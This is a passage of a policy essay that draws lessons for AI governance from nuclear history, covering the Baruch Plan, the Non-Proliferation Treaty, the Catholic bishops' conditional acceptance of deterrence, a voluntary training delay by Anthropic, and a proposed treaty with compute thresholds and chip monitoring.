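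The records of that process also show that the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, suggested plants should spend up to $100 to prevent each person-rem, a unit of radiation dose added up across a population. It argued that this matched the cost of saving lives by other means, an appeal to consistency much like the one defenders of the yardstick view make. The argument wasn't unreasonable, but the NRC, which didn't share the industry's financial interests, adopted $1,000 for its trial.

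Citizens' assemblies are another option. Robert Dahl, the critic of nuclear guardianship, later proposed a "minipopulus" of about 1,000 randomly chosen citizens who would study one issue for perhaps a year. South Korea tried something similar in 2017, when its government paused construction of two reactors and asked a panel of 471 citizens whether to finish them. At first, more than a third of the public was undecided. After studying and debating the evidence, 59.5% of the panel voted to resume construction, though a majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. The government followed both recommendations.

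The Korean panel shows that ordinary people can judge a technical risk and reach a somewhat nuanced conclusion. But it considered a narrow question and heard from experts who could describe reactor accidents from experience. A panel on superintelligence would hear from some experts who put the danger near zero and others who put it near certainty. It would also represent only one country, while the risk would fall on everyone.

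Starr's division of labour still seems the best starting point. An elected legislature, perhaps advised by a citizens' assembly, would decide how much risk is acceptable, and a regulator would turn that decision into tests that companies would have to pass. On the yardstick view, such consultation looks unnecessary because the public has already decided how much risk it will accept. On the warning view, consultation should come before anyone builds the system, which is possible with AI because governments can license the companies. Most voters already want independent safety standards.

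### The bishops' conditional acceptance

Some risks may be acceptable for a limited time or on certain terms. In *The Challenge of Peace*, a letter approved in May 1983, the US Catholic bishops gave nuclear deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". Pope John Paul II had told the United Nations a year earlier that deterrence could still be morally acceptable as a step towards progressive disarmament.

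The bishops set fairly specific conditions. Nuclear weapons could serve only to prevent others from using theirs, so the bishops rejected plans to fight and win a nuclear war. They also rejected the pursuit of nuclear superiority and wanted governments to judge each new weapon by whether it made disarmament more or less likely. The bishops did more than tolerate the weapons, because they had examined the alternatives and approved of deterrence for the time being.

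But the bishops set no date for disarmament and didn't define sufficient progress. The world's stock of warheads kept growing for three years. In 1988 the bishops reviewed the situation and kept their conditional acceptance of deterrence. Ten years later, 75 American bishops connected with the peace group Pax Christi declared that the United States had not met the conditions and that deterrence was no longer morally acceptable. In 2017 Pope Francis condemned both the possession of nuclear weapons and the threat to use them, and the Holy See ratified the UN treaty that bans them.

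After the bishops' letter, 34 years passed before the head of the Church clearly withdrew its acceptance of deterrence. A defender of deterrence could argue that the large cuts of the 1990s were the progress the bishops had asked for. Because the bishops had not said how to measure progress, nobody could show that this was wrong. When the Church did withdraw its acceptance, no nuclear state gave up its weapons, because the Church could not enforce its conditions and the governments had never agreed to them.

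A government that accepts a risk from AI on conditions should therefore specify what companies must do and by when, choose somebody independent to check, and decide in advance what happens if a company misses the deadline. The bishops' acceptance continued by default when the conditions went unmet. Under a licence that expires, by contrast, a company would have to stop unless it could show that it had complied.

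The EU code includes some of this. Before releasing a model, a company must report the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the company has to update the report and may have to restrict or recall the model. The Commission can step in if the company doesn't. But the company writes the conditions itself, and it can't recall an open-weight model.

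### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic provided a test of voluntary restraint on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model for at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.) No incident had prompted the decision. The company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

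Unlike the bishops' acceptance of nuclear weapons, Anthropic's delay has an end date. A deadline for disarmament would have ended the permission to keep the weapons, whereas Anthropic's promise to wait expires in January, and the company can then start training unless it decides to wait longer. The pause on releases lasts until Anthropic's filters are good enough, but Anthropic judges when they are. A voluntary delay also doesn't oblige its competitors to wait.

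The six-week training delay would also do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone them by a median of two to three days. Six weeks may still be useful if engineers have particular weaknesses to fix, and a leading company has now shown that it can stop without a disaster forcing it to. People who see nuclear history as a warning would want a regulator to decide when training resumes. An advocate of the yardstick view might think the delay was more than society had asked for, though that would be hard to reconcile with the polls.

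### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Countries that compete over AI will be reluctant to accept limits that their rivals can ignore. The United States faced this problem in 1946, when it alone had the bomb and proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed largely about who would give something up first. Under the American plan, other countries would first submit to inspection and control, and the United States would surrender its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy the weapons first and work out the controls afterwards.

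Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan, also insisted that no country be able to veto the punishment of violators. He had a point, since a rule that one member can veto is weak. But the Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, was usually outnumbered at the United Nations and relied on its veto for protection. Hatz reports Zaidi and Dafoe's finding that concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics also weakened support for the plan.

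The Baruch Plan's failure does not show that international control was impossible. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which leaders took seriously proposals that would normally have looked naive. The shock of the atomic bomb had made leaders willing to consider them. For AI, the difficulty is that an agreement to prevent superintelligence has to come before the event that would shock governments into signing it.

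### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty traded

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons for the time being, but promised not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

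Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and today there are nine. The treaty helped by giving governments some assurance that their neighbours were holding back too, but many countries never wanted nuclear weapons and others relied on American protection.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's failures are useful as well. Its promise to disarm has no deadline, the same weakness as in the bishops' conditions, and countries without the weapons have complained about this for decades. Before 1991, inspectors mostly checked sites that governments had declared, and they missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

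A similar bargain for AI might give countries access to safe systems if they agreed not to build dangerous ones. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals that Hatz reviews, combines regulation at home with sharing the benefits of AI and withholding essential hardware from countries that don't take part. Hatz notes the criticism that a club of advanced states may deepen global inequality, as the nuclear treaty did. Exempting the leading countries would also create a safety problem that the nuclear treaty could partly avoid. The five recognised nuclear states could keep their bombs without using them, but if the leading AI countries continued towards superintelligence, the main danger would remain.

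### A treaty against premature superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) proposes a treaty that would stop the leaders in AI too. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, which could later admit other countries. People could keep using existing AI systems, but nobody could train much more powerful ones until researchers had solved the main safety problems, which might take decades.

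The treaty would limit the amount of computing that a developer can use to train a model:

| Computing used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Scher and colleagues propose an upper limit on training compute that is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and the EU lets companies exceed its threshold if they follow the rules. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can already download, took roughly four and five times the proposed limit to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

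To check compliance, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and inspect how their owners use them. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The two limits fit together reasonably well. Suppose each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half of an H100's peak speed for low-precision work. Sixteen chips would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need about two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of a permitted cluster could therefore secretly train a model that should have had approval, but would struggle to train a prohibited one. Several hidden clusters working together would be faster, so inspectors would still need to find them.

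Better algorithms are a more serious weakness. If researchers cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, then after three years a model at the limit would match one that needs 27 times as much computing today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier. Ideas take up no physical space, so inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to find secret research. These methods may work less well if AI agents do most of the research, because fewer people would know enough to report it.

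The proposal acknowledges that countries would also give up useful AI, investors and companies would lose money, inspections might expose secrets, and some governments might abuse the new powers. The United States would surrender its technological lead, which avoids the fault that the Soviet Union saw in the Baruch Plan but makes it harder to win American support for the treaty. Enforcement would begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans, and members could disrupt a project that continued anyway. Such disruption would carry some of the same risks of escalation as MAIM, though the members would have agreed on the rules beforehand.

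Scher and colleagues think an American pause without a treaty might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would fail within perhaps two years unless they enforced it in other countries. They also compare AI with nuclear power, where regulators demand strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely than a 10% chance of extinction, and far less deadly. They see the safety standard for reactors as the relevant nuclear precedent.

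An advocate of the yardstick view would probably wait until both sides had the technology and then negotiate, as the superpowers did over their nuclear arsenals. With superintelligence, that may be too late. People who reject the comparison can fairly say that algorithms are harder to inspect than uranium, but governments can count the chips that the largest training runs need. Limiting those runs looks more practical than banning research worldwide, and governments could start there while they worked on the harder parts of an agreement. The treaty proposal would build up to the full agreement in stages.

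They wrote in 2025 that the political will for a treaty did not exist. Uuk reports that by November 2026 the EU was renewing its push for a global pact, after Donald Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expected it to take time. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the signatories of the open letter want the EU to support it.
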